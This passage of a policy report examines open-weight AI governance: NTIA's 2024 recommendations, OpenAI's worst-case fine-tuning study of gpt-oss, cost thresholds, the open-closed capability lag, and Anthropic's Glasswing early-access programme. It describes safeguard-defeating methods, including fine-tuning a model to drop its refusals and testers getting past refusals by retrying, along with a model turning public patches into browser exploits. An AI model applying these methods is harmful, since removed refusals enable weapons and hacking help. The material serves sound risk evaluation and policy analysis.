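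The NTIA thought a ban would prevent researchers and the government from gathering the evidence they needed. It might also push talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries continued to publish similar models. Restricting only the models defined in the executive order would also fail to stop some of the clearest existing harms. People were already making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with open image models much too small to meet the definition.

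It also rejected a hands-off policy, which would make it harder for the government to understand new risks and prepare for them. Its plan had three steps:

1. Collect evidence. The government should study models, support outside research, and encourage or, where appropriate, require audits. It should keep a list of specific risks, with warning signs for each.
2. Evaluate the evidence. It should compare the warning signs with thresholds set in advance, track how far open models are behind closed ones, and hire people with the technical, legal and social expertise to judge the results.
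3. Act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It could restrict access to a class of models, or reduce the danger in another way, for example by controlling the materials needed for a weapon.

The plan included closed models because they usually gain new abilities first. By testing them, the government could learn what open models might soon be able to do while it still had time to act. This partly answers CAIP's concern that a restriction could come too late.

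An appendix to NTIA's report illustrates how an agency might make such a decision, using the example of an AI model that makes it easier to build a weapon. The agency would ask how much training a person still needs and how hard the materials are to get. If only someone with a specialised doctorate could build the weapon, using heavily regulated materials, the agency would do nothing. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build it with materials that anyone may legally buy from a specialist supplier, the agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build it even though the materials are heavily regulated, the only option in the example is to restrict the models.

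NTIA offered this as an illustration and proposed no real thresholds. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that proof of a danger might come only after a model's release. Waiting for evidence was therefore a reasonable policy only if the government built the monitoring system.

### How it used OpenAI's comment

NTIA cited OpenAI's comment twice. The first time, it repeated OpenAI's report that it had closed the hackers' accounts, which supported the view that hosted models are safer for national security. But NTIA added that the hackers had chosen closed models, and that adversaries might continue to do so even when open ones are available. OpenAI had used the case to show what misuse a host can stop, but NTIA also took it as a sign that keeping weights private does not keep hostile governments from using a model.

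The second citation supports a point about uncertainty by quoting OpenAI's statement that scholars disagree about how likely catastrophic risks are and how soon they might arise. The NTIA did not cite OpenAI's proposed testing rule or its cost threshold.

The NTIA mentioned OpenAI's preparedness work and a similar policy from Anthropic as a possible basis for industry-wide standards, while describing the hands-off policy that it went on to reject. Its own recommendations called for more outside checking than OpenAI had asked for. It said the government should define which models need testing before their weights are released, and that the results should be public as far as possible. It also wanted independent or government audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones.

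The Open Technology Institute, which promotes fair access to technology, welcomed the report on the day it came out, in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). NTIA left developers free to publish weights, as the institute and other supporters of openness wanted, but kept the option to restrict publication later.

### After the report

NTIA's monitoring plan relied partly on Executive Order 14110. The order directed the government to collect safety test results from the developers of certain powerful models, and it started a drive to hire AI specialists. Both would have helped with monitoring. President Trump rescinded the order less than six months after NTIA published its report, so the plan lost some of the support it relied on. Developers could still publish open weights, since there were no restrictions on them to remove.

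In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. Like Meta's filing, it argued that open American models could become global standards. It also asked the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks, so the government still planned to do some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted.

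Meta became more cautious about its own releases. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta still opposed government limits, and in 2026 it signed the same letter against "premature restrictions" as OpenAI. Both positions are consistent with its 2024 filing, which asked the government to let developers choose. But Meta had also argued that the world would build on American technology if American models were open. That benefit depends on companies continuing to publish them.

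## Where the filings disagree and what the evidence shows

In 2024, much of the disagreement was about things nobody had tried. OpenAI believed that developers could test how dangerous a modified model might become, that they should test the expensive models, and that early access to a dangerous model would help defenders prepare. By late 2026, OpenAI had run one of these tests, Anthropic had given defenders early access to a model, and several groups had measured how quickly open-weight models catch up.

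### Can a developer test the worst case?

In its comment, OpenAI asked developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, how a malicious user might modify it. The Johns Hopkins center doubted that an ability the developer left out would remain absent, and MIRI thought researchers understood models too poorly to be confident about them.

OpenAI applied its own proposal to gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight language models it published on 5 August 2025. It had postponed the release in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters but runs on a single high-end chip. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) quotes the company's NTIA comment on malicious modification and then describes the company's tests.

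In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train OpenAI's further. Acting as this attacker, they produced a copy that almost never refused dangerous requests and was as capable as the original. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

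The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. The biology version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

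The extra hacking training helped very little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without help. The model mostly failed for reasons not specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified version of gpt-oss did not reach High, and OpenAI released the weights. But the margin in biology may have been thin, because gpt-oss was probably not far behind ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology and would offer only with strong safeguards.

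The comparison with other open-weight models also changed during the work. SecureBio had found the modified gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI decided that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. gpt-oss now looked safer by comparison, although it was no less capable. Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach High without any one making a big jump. They had also modified only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models.

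OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that are not available online. OpenAI turned down an urgent recommendation to repeat all the tests with better supporting software, which can let a model make several attempts and keep the best. It had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. Leaving this out is still a gap in a worst-case study, because attackers can choose their own software and have much longer to improve it.

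The study also offers evidence on whether removing dangerous training material can protect an open-weight model. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This fairly light reduction made no clear difference. The researchers did not test what would happen if an attacker trained the model on the removed documents.

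In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar, reducing the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights, as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot offered the model on its own service first and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its results until then.

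Outsiders can settle much of this question by trying to make the released models more dangerous than their developers estimated. If nobody makes gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did in its test, that test was a good estimate of the worst case. If someone can cheaply restore the hacking ability that Moonshot removed, developers should not count that kind of removal as a safeguard.

### How OpenAI changed its own rules

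The gpt-oss tests used a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published in April 2025. It covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research.

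For biology, OpenAI now rates a model High if it gives a beginner meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is useful for open-weight models because a competitor's release cannot lower the rating.

The rules for the most dangerous models also changed. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if safeguards brought its rating down to High or below. Under the 2025 version, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The new rule first mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released it that week (International Business Times, *OpenAI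 Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026).

In 2024 OpenAI thought it mattered little that open-weight developers could not rely on system-level safeguards, because no model was very dangerous yet. It matters a great deal with Astra. OpenAI published more open weights after gpt-oss, but for a much narrower purpose. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes two versions of gpt-oss that check text against a safety policy written by the developer using them.

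The US government does not seem to be filling the gap in outside review. A voluntary White House framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Does cost pick out the dangerous models?

OpenAI wanted catastrophic-risk tests for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create. NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, at about $100 million, so it fell below that threshold on training cost alone.

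The gap is much larger for gpt-oss-120b. Its training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million to $6.3 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, or about 2 to 3 per cent of $200 million. Yet with further training, the model matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests. This cost estimate leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and the years of research behind OpenAI's training methods. A newcomer would therefore have to spend far more to build the same model, while someone who downloads the weights pays none of these costs.

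If OpenAI's rule counts only the training run, it would not have required any catastrophic-risk test of gpt-oss. OpenAI was right to run the tests anyway, because they showed how close the model came to o3.

OpenAI's other reason for the threshold, that testing could be too expensive for small developers, is better supported. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least $1 million to spend on computing, and a university laboratory imitating such an attacker would probably also have to pay for software and specialists that OpenAI already had.

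NTIA gave another reason to distrust simple thresholds. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. This is a good argument against a size threshold like the one in the executive order, but a weaker one against a training-cost threshold, since a small model can be expensive to train if the developer uses enough data. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown about threefold each year since 2022.

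Z.ai, a Chinese company, is a better example of the problem with cost. It announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and advertised its "emergent cyber capabilities". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from post-training, the later stages in which a developer refines a model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that by October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai could have left out the cost of the base model under a rule that counted only new spending. Even a rule that counted all of the developer's spending would miss an outsider who downloads a base model for free and spends a little to make it more dangerous.

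Cost is a reasonable clue to which model will be the first with a new ability, but a poor way to decide which later models need testing. A single model that was cheap by any accounting and reached High after modification would refute OpenAI's threshold. Showing that the threshold works would be harder, because researchers would need the full cost of many models, which companies rarely publish. Giving every strong model a quick capability test, then running expensive tests on those that do well, would avoid most of the difficulty of working out costs.

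### How much time does hosting buy?

OpenAI suggested that a developer with a dangerous model might first offer limited hosted access while others strengthened their defences. CAIP wanted the weights of dangerous models to stay private, but Meta warned that other countries would publish strong models anyway. The time defenders get depends partly on the open-closed lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

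NTIA's 2024 report gave estimates from six months to a year and a half. Since then, Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | July 2024 | General | 6 to 18 months |
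| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The newer estimates are at or below the low end of the 2024 range. AISI also found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. But the estimated lag depends on the tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some open models may have been trained on the public questions, which would make them look better than they are.

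A lag measured in months can also understate a large difference in ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, an overall hacking score of 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

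Built-in refusals give little protection once an open-weight model can hack. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. According to NIST, American testers reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software flaws.

It is harder to say how often criminals use open-weight or hosted models. OpenAI has continued to report attackers who use AI. Wallace and colleagues cite its 2024 and 2025 reports on phishing and attack code, and note that many open-weight models are freely available in versions with the refusals removed. No developer has logs of what people do with those versions, so a count of known cases would probably make hosted models look worse by comparison.

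Experiments show what attackers could do with open-weight models. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public as code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, told The Next Web that this was overstated because attackers change tactics faster than an organisation like a hospital can.

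### Early access in practice

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a real trial of OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their software.

Large companies seem to have made good use of the time. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which other software depends on.

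The open-source work went more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 97, or 6 per cent, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes, or 12 per cent, according to Anthropic (2026). These totals include flaws found by its other Claude models.

The models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and had confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. The share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed could therefore be higher than 12 per cent.

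Other problems make Glasswing look less successful. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, fewer than the number of duplicate or withdrawn reports. VulnCheck also found several cases where the fix seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, so someone else may deserve the credit. Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

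If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, one that hacks as well as Mythos Preview would appear in October or November 2026. At the start of November, about 88 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix. Fixes also protect only the people who install them, and the Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers before users receive it.

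Early access helped, but mainly organisations with enough staff to act on what the model found. Open-source projects had too few people to check and fix the flaws within a few months. More money for maintainers might achieve as much as a longer delay. The most useful measure is the share of serious flaws that users have patched by the time an open-weight model can find and exploit them. If that share remains low after several programmes like Glasswing, hosting a model first will have delayed the danger but done little to reduce it.
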